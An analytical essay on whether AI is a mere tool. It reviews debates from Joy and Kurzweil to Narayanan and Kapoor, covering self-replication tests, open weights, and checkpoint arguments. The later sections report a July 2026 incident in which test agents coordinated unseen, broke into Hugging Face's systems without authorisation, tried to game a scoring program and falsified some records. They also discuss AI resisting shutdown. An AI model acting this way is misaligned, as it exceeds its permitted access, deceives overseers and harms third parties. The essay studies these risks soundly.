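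Joy knew that checking compliance would be the hard part, especially where forbidden work is difficult to tell from legitimate work. Commercial laboratories use much the same equipment for both. He therefore expected inspections on an unprecedented scale, with some loss of privacy and commercial secrecy. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it. Nobody has built an inspection system of that kind for biotechnology or nanotechnology.

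#### How much to give up

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, largely agreed with him about the dangers but disagreed about how much research people should give up. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he calls renouncing all technology, a wish he attributes to the terrorist Ted Kaczynski, "neither desirable nor feasible". He also calls the milder idea of giving up whole fields, such as nanotechnology, "untenable".

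Kurzweil thought giving up nanotechnology was unfeasible because there was no single project to cancel. Nanotechnology came from a general trend towards smaller devices, which many companies and laboratories were pursuing for different reasons. A government ban, he argued, would drive the work underground and leave it to the least responsible people. He thought giving it up was also undesirable because the sick would lose future treatments. But he accepted what he called fine-grained relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can replicate in the natural environment. He also liked the idea of making replicating machines get their instructions from a central computer, so that people could cut them off.

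Events since 2000 have mostly favoured this narrower approach. No government has given up nanotechnology or genetic engineering as a whole, and both have brought useful products. Many scientists and funders have agreed not to create mirror bacteria while continuing to work on mirror molecules, which is close to what Kurzweil had in mind. This promise is easier than most because nobody can yet make mirror bacteria and few people expect to profit from them.

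Narrow limits on a technology can fail too. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, although most researchers in the field thought this far too early to try. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, but nobody could undo the edits.

Kurzweil used computer viruses to test whether defences can keep up with things that copy themselves. He estimated that the harm from viruses was less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit from computers and networks, and he expected a much stronger response to anything lethal. Computer networks have survived, as he predicted. But a little over two years later, the Slammer worm spread faster than people could respond. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost businesses about $10 billion, by an American government estimate, although Microsoft had already released a fix for the main flaw it used.

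COVID-19 was a better test of his claim about lethal replicators. Governments closed borders and paid for vaccines on a scale no computer virus has prompted. But a strong response is of limited use if it comes after the replicators have doubled in number many times, and the World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic had led to nearly 15 million deaths by the end of 2021.

#### What society does to a technology

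In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who both studied how people use technology, argued that Joy had considered only the technology. They held that society and technology shape each other. Laws, protests, markets and professional habits can slow or redirect a technology, and a forecast that omits them will make it look unstoppable.

Brown and Duguid cite many failed forecasts. In 1940 a physicist predicted family homes and rockets powered by uranium. In 1974 experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear power stations by the end of the century, but there were about 100. The economist Thomas Malthus reasoned that population would double every 25 years, and so grow 256-fold in two centuries, while food production would grow only nine-fold. The world's population in fact grew about six-fold. Brown and Duguid add that exaggerated fears can also do harm, since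 Malthus's argument helped to justify harsh laws against the poor.

But these examples show only that simple extrapolation is unreliable, and it can underestimate a danger as well as overestimate it. Using them as evidence that a particular new danger is small has the same weakness as the loose hammer analogy, which relies on the many inventions that did not destroy humanity.

A stronger argument is that every replicator needs a suitable environment, and people can often change that environment even when they can't attack the replicator itself. Sewers and handwashing do this for germs, and disconnecting a computer does it for a worm. Ring vaccination is a good example, because it immunizes the people a virus could infect next. Whether people could do the same to an AI system by switching it off is a separate dispute.

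A virus needs its host to live only long enough to infect somebody else. Smallpox killed a large share of its victims and still survived for at least 3,000 years. Brown and Duguid therefore go too far when they suggest that a virus must not be too efficient or it will kill its host and so destroy its own environment.

Genetically modified food was their main example of social brakes. In the late 1990s its spread looked inevitable, but within a few years European regulators, Indian protesters and worried shoppers had obstructed it. StarLink, a modified maize that American regulators had approved only as animal feed, turned up in human food in 2000. Its maker had earned less than $1 million from licensing it and was spending hundreds of millions to deal with the contamination, and one supporter of modified food declared the whole industry dead.

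The genetically modified crop industry recovered, and farmers now plant more than four times the area they planted in 2000, which was about 44 million hectares. Public resistance kept most of these crops out of European fields and changed how companies tested and sold them elsewhere, but it did not halt the technology. Brown and Duguid were right that public resistance can restrain a technology, and they never claimed that it always would. Their example suggests that such resistance works better in one region than across the world, which matters if something released in one place could spread everywhere.

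Their judgement of computers has proved poor. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from building a machine with the linguistic skill and learning ability of a five-year-old, and that chatty robots were well beyond reach. By 2026, hundreds of millions of people were holding ordinary conversations with software. Joy had thought intelligent robots possible by 2030, which seems less far-fetched now than it did in 2001.

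Brown and Duguid thought Joy was right to raise the alarm because a good warning could prevent the disaster it described. They hoped he would turn out to be wrong partly because people had listened to him. The lack of any such disaster since 2000 can't easily settle the dispute, since either the danger was smaller than Joy believed or people did enough to avoid it. For nanomachines that could overrun the living world, the first explanation is much more likely, because nobody has yet learned how to build one.

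## Is AI like a hammer?

Software that can write programs and carry out long tasks already exists, unlike the nanomachines Joy feared. Whether the hammer analogy works for such AI depends on how closely it resembles a tool, which may differ between current and future systems.

### The best case for the tool view

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best case that AI is a tool in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that people can and should keep AI under control, and that this requires neither drastic laws nor a scientific breakthrough. They still consider AI important, and compare it with electricity and the internet rather than with hammers.

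Narayanan and Kapoor first argue that new technologies take time to have an effect. After researchers invent a method, companies have to build products with it, and customers then have to change how they work. Factory owners needed about 40 years to get much benefit from electric power, because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Hospitals and airlines adopt new software especially slowly, because mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if the methods improve quickly. That would give people time to find and correct faults.

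Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. A program might be able to manage a bank's investments brilliantly, but it can't move any money until the bank gives it access. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system told to make paperclips turns the whole world into them. They reply that a system that took its orders so literally would fail at simpler tasks long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Owners can also restrict a system's access, monitor what it does and install automatic cut-offs, as they do with other dangerous machinery.

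They treat misuse in a similar way. A model asked for a persuasive email can't distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, so they would rather improve email filters than rely on the model to refuse. This makes sense for fraud, where each attempt does limited harm and people can adjust their defences after a failure. It is less reassuring for anything like Bostrom's easy nukes, where one successful attempt could kill 100,000 people.

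Unlike the hammer analogy, this argument rests on reasons specific to AI, and evidence could count against it. It would be weaker if companies gave AI systems wide access before the systems had proved reliable, or if systems that behaved well in small jobs behaved badly in large ones.

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of shared conclusions with forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years and may kill everyone. Both groups expected AI to remain a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", roughly a system that can do nearly everything people can. They also agreed that such a system would not be normal if people developed and deployed it in the near future. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how soon that could happen, which comparing AI with older tools cannot settle.

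In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig answer the view that AI is just a tool by saying that almost any technology can do harm in the wrong hands, but with AI "the wrong hands might belong to the technology itself". Grey and Segerie (2025) make the same distinction in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, separating misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, from misalignment, in which a system pursues something its makers did not intend. The hammer analogy covers only misuse, because a hammer can break but can't pursue a goal its owner didn't choose.

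Like Harari's example of a knife that decides for itself, this difference doesn't show how large the harm could be. Anyone who thinks AI could threaten humanity also has to explain how the harm could become that large and why nobody could stop it.

### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, combine these two requirements in one definition. They call an AI system or technology prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and the change would be unstoppable. Unstoppable means that no group of people alive at the time could halt or reverse the change, even if all its members suddenly agreed to.

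This is a very strict standard. Petrol engines are not prepotent, because people could end most of their effect on the climate if everyone agreed to stop burning fossil fuels, however unlikely such an agreement is. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that AI might also cause a human extinction that people could have prevented at every point but didn't. They mostly leave this case aside, although the history of leaded petrol suggests that people often fail to stop harms they could have stopped.

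They describe three abilities that might make a system prepotent. It might do science and engineering better than all the leading human experts together, persuade nations to give up control of their resources, or copy itself and use up physical resources faster than people could respond. None of these requires a system to surpass people at everything. A virus can kill a large animal without being more intelligent, because it only has to get past the immune system.

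Critch and Krueger think people probably wouldn't survive a prepotent system unless its makers took great care. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, complex food and a narrow range of temperatures, whereas machines can already work under the sea, in space and on Mars. Many large changes to the Earth would therefore kill people without harming machines. Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrary prepotent system to an arbitrary planet, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable for humans.

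The comparison with a planet is flawed because engineers choose and train AI systems to be useful to people, so the effects of those systems are not a random sample of everything that could happen to the Earth. But a system that is useful in ordinary work might not be safe with that much power. Critch and Krueger accept that the odds depend on how much effort people put into safety, but they don't estimate those odds.

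All of this is about systems that might exist one day. In 2020 they wrote that the AI of the time posed no existential risk because its abilities and uses were too limited. We can infer little from that about the systems of 2026, which can do far more. Still, people who are very worried about future AI may think present systems are fairly safe. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent, but called the risk from existing models low.

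### Can AI copy itself?

Copying looks like the easiest of the three abilities, because a trained model is a file of weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transmit in about 13 minutes.

Running the copy is harder because the weights have to fit into the memory of specialised chips. If each chip holds 141 gigabytes, the model needs eight of them, and a server with eight costs several hundred thousand dollars. If the world has ten million suitable chips, they could run 1.25 million copies at once. A single copy would reach that number after about 20 doublings, but the chips' owners would surely notice well before then that their computers were no longer doing their usual work.

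A worm such as Slammer didn't have this problem, because it was almost three billion times smaller than this model and could run on ordinary office machines. But Slammer had only one method of attack, while an AI system might try another if a defender blocked the first. One running copy of an AI model can also work on many tasks at once, and smaller models need much less hardware.

For AI, R is the number of new running copies that each copy sets up before somebody shuts it down. To set one up, a system would have to get hold of computers, obtain its own weights, install them and keep the copy running. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests skills like these separately. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* said in December 2025 that the best models had gone from passing fewer than 5 per cent of these tests to passing more than 60 per cent in two years. AISI ran the tests in simplified,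 controlled settings and thought an attempt under real conditions would be unlikely to succeed. It had not seen any model try to copy itself spontaneously.

A system that passes 60 per cent of separate tests may complete a whole job much less often. If the job has four steps, each works 60 per cent of the time and one failure ends the attempt, the system completes the job about 13 per cent of the time (0.6^4). The true figure could be higher if the system can try again, or close to zero if one step is much harder than the others. The calculation also leaves out anybody trying to stop the system.

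In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in China reported that two openly available models had copied themselves, one in 50 per cent of trials and the other in 90 per cent. But the copies ran on the same computer, and the researchers had given the models access to everything they needed. The experiment shows that a model can copy and start a file, which is the easy part, but provides little evidence about whether it could spread among computers whose owners objected.

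### Published weights

Software can be impossible to recall even if it can't copy itself, because people can copy it. But a company can withdraw a model if it keeps the weights on its own computers and customers use the model over the internet. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to its model GPT-4o within days because the new version flattered people excessively. Customers can make withdrawing a model harder, as Collingridge would have expected. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT that August, so many people complained that it soon brought the model back for paying users.

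Once a company has published a model's weights, anyone may have kept a copy, and nobody can withdraw every copy. Weights can also leak. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about two weeks somebody had posted the weights online. Users can also undo a published model's safeguards. Later in 2023, researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's open models for less than $200.

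The danger of such a release depends on what the model can do. In 2024 Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add beyond that of closed models, search engines and other existing tools. For example, the test of a claim that an open model helps people make biological weapons is how much more it helps than a library or a web search, and whether existing defences would still work. They found that most studies of the dangers had not made this comparison properly. A US government review used a similar test in July 2024 and concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, though it recommended that officials keep watching for new risks.

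The test is sensible for a single release but can mislead over a series. If each new open model adds 7 per cent to the risk from the tools already available, ten releases nearly double the risk, even though each increase is small. To detect this cumulative increase, a regulator would also have to compare each model with a fixed starting point.

Open release also has benefits. Independent researchers can examine the models, small companies can adapt them, and no single firm controls what everybody may use. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies and leave society dependent on those companies' security, so they would rather prepare for the spread of dangerous abilities.

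The time that restrictions could gain depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In late 2025 AISI estimated the lag at four to eight months, while the research group Epoch AI estimated an average of about three. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many models from other developers, including open ones, will soon match OpenAI's own models at finding and exploiting security flaws. OpenAI has a commercial interest in how people see its open rivals, but the prediction is consistent with the earlier estimates.

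Even a few months can be valuable if defenders use them, though Slammer infected machines whose owners had had months to install a patch. Developers may be able to make the release safer. In 2025 researchers from AISI and the non-profit EleutherAI removed texts relevant to biological weapons from a model's training data. The model then resisted a good deal of further training meant to teach it that knowledge. It could still use such information if a person included it in a question, so this method would hinder beginners more than experts.

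### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. An agent is a model that can take many steps, such as running programs, without a person approving each one. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It used weaker safeguards than in its public products but meant to keep the agents cut off from the internet and from one another.

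METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack with a colleague from Redwood Research. According to its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

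Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed came from this group. The agents looked for other ways to get a passing score. OpenAI emphasises that they were looking for solutions online, whereas METR thinks the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked. In either case the attack was pointless, because the scoring program did not make the check the agents were trying to get round.

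Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and went ahead anyway. Agents can do this without malice. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was finding out what it could do and behaving somewhat cautiously.

#### How people found and stopped it

OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. In late May, a team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. In early July, heavy activity by agents took down an internal service, but the managers who handled the outage did not know what the team had seen. They repaired the service and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents were communicating again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

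The attack began on 11 July and faded after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Meanwhile, agents turned to OpenAI's own network, and on 19 July a security alert finally led staff to begin stopping the tests. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI discovered its part in the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details and learned that they had already been cancelled.

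OpenAI said on 21 July that it was responsible, and it restricted access to the weights of the model that had caused most of the damage. The agents had run programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and taken a limited amount of private data. This was a serious crime by ordinary standards, but the harm was small and endurable on Bostrom's grid.

The account has weaknesses. METR spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous records, though it says those agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. About 7 per cent of the records METR evaluated contained entries that the agents had falsified, all on a small scale.

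#### What each side can take from it

People who see AI as a tool can point out that the causes were familiar. OpenAI set faulty tasks, weakened its safeguards and overlooked warnings, and the agents stopped when people ended the tests. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. If so, the solution is the kind of monitoring and restricted access that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But OpenAI was judging its own safeguards after the event, and it had relaxed them for some of its most capable systems, which needed them most.

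The incident also supports Russell and Norvig. People chose the test, but the agents chose the target, recruited one another and divided up the work, none of which a hammer can do. A defender of the tool view could still call the episode human error, since people built the agents and failed to contain them. Swoboda and colleagues discuss a similar argument, that AI endangers humanity only in combination with human weaknesses. They object that if every failure to foresee or prevent harm counts as a human weakness, the claim is true of any technology and doesn't help us decide which dangers to study.

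OpenAI had started every agent in the incident, so the large number came from mass production, not from AI copying itself. The plan did spread, because each agent that found the messages could take up goals it had not been given. This resembles the way neighbours drew one another into the killing in Rwanda more than it resembles a virus, except that no person had to agree to each step. The agents' errors were therefore not independent, and a company that runs thousands of copies of one model can't assume that they will fail one at a time.

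### Would people have chances to intervene?

OpenAI regained control after missing several opportunities, and some sceptics think humanity would also have many opportunities to stop a dangerous AI. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made the most detailed version of this argument in 2023, calling the opportunities "natural checkpoints".

They start from the ways one species has driven another to extinction: competing for resources, hunting and changing the environment. They argue that AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and data centres. A superintelligent AI, one better than people at almost any mental task, would presumably see this and want to keep people alive. It could do without them only if the economy were fully automated, from mines to chip factories, and people could reconsider at each stage of building such an economy.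 AI also could not hunt people unless somebody gave it control of weapons, which governments could refuse to do.

Swoboda and colleagues set out the general argument, which they also find in remarks by Steven Pinker and Eric Schmidt, as follows:

1. An AI could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints, such as its construction, its control of resources, its access to weapons and any attempt to switch it off.
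2. At each checkpoint people would have an opportunity to intervene.
3. Therefore people can prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

Pinker advises simply not building a malevolent, all-powerful computer. Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that if AI were killing people, they would notice and turn the computers off. He has since said that AI poses an existential risk, though he was thinking mainly of people misusing it.

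The argument is sound in that a path to extinction would be long and blocking one essential step would be enough. It is weaker as a forecast, because people who can intervene may not do so. Suppose there are five checkpoints, and people have a 90 per cent chance of stopping the danger at each. If the chances are independent, the danger gets past all five once in 100,000 times. But suppose there is also a one-in-ten chance of a fierce race between companies or countries, in which people fail to stop the danger at each checkpoint 80 per cent of the time. The danger then gets through about once in 30 times (0.1 × 0.8^5), so, as with the hammers, a common cause of failure matters more than the average failure rate.

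Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints would be nearly useless against a superintelligence, because it could earn money on financial markets, deceive people, break into military networks and copy itself before anybody tried to shut it down. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* argues that even a system that didn't care about its survival would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it would then fail at its objective. The article compares hoping to switch off a superintelligent AI with hoping to beat AlphaGo, a champion Go program, just by putting stones on the right squares.

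These replies assume a system already far better than people at everything relevant, so they are strongest in the case we have the least evidence about. Go players also start with similar resources, whereas people would start with control of the buildings, the power supply and the law. Great skill might overcome those advantages, but that needs a separate argument, as Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power suggests.

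An AI's dependence on people is not much protection either. It would give the AI a reason to keep enough people working to run its power stations, but no reason to leave them free or to keep everybody alive. The protection would also weaken as companies automated more work, which they have strong commercial reasons to do.

The best chance to prevent harm therefore comes before anyone builds such a system, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people would use that chance well. Developers would have to recognise the danger in advance, although new models have shown abilities that nobody predicted. They would then have to agree to stop, and when an open letter in 2023 asked for a six-month pause, no leading company joined in. The July incident is evidence about the first problem. Richards and colleagues expected people to know in advance when the danger was becoming real, but OpenAI took about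 seven weeks to understand what its staff had first seen in May.

Some sceptics say that AI can destroy humanity only if a whole series of conditions holds, so one failure would prevent it. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) reply in *AI Risk Skepticism* that AI is already harmful and becomes more dangerous as it becomes more sophisticated. This is probably true, but it is a worse reply because any one of the conditions could still fail, even if AI does a great deal of harm along the way.

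### From severe disruption to extinction

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) examines the possible failures in order, without estimating how likely they are. In its main example, AI causes a serious effect in the world, the effect spreads widely, attempts to stop it fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and people then fail to survive or recover. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step needs its own evidence, because proof of one step is little evidence for the next.

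The claim that AI could cause human extinction needs the most evidence because, as with nuclear war and extreme warming, anyone making it has to explain why no group of survivors could adapt. That is just as hard to explain if an AI causes one of those disasters, unless the AI then keeps searching for survivors to kill, and nobody has shown that such an AI is possible.

By this standard, the July incident is evidence only for the early steps. Agents did something harmful that nobody had asked for, the activity spread among hundreds of them, and the first attempts to stop it failed. Later attempts succeeded, and the harm never came near a catastrophe, but this does not prove that people could stop a much more capable system.

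Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a gap between what AI can do and what people can control, which widens if AI's abilities grow faster than control. They admit that neither ability nor control has an agreed measure, and that a widening gap doesn't prove control has become inadequate, since the safeguards may have been stronger than necessary to begin with. The idea is useful for deciding what to monitor, but not yet for estimating how close the danger is.

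Some definitions of existential risk include permanent disempowerment as well as extinction and a permanent collapse of civilisation. In that case, humanity would lose its influence over the future for good, though people might remain healthy and even rich. This could happen without a disaster if governments and companies handed over one decision after another to AI until they had no realistic way to take them back. Delegation alone would not be enough, because people who can still replace or overrule the system have kept their influence.

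Someone who argues that AI could disempower humanity doesn't have to explain how everyone would die, but does have to show that the loss of power would be permanent. People have often recovered freedoms that seemed lost, usually because their rulers depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to obey. Extensive automation might remove that dependence. Experience with present AI systems can't tell us whether it would do so everywhere and permanently, which depends on future institutions as much as on future machines.
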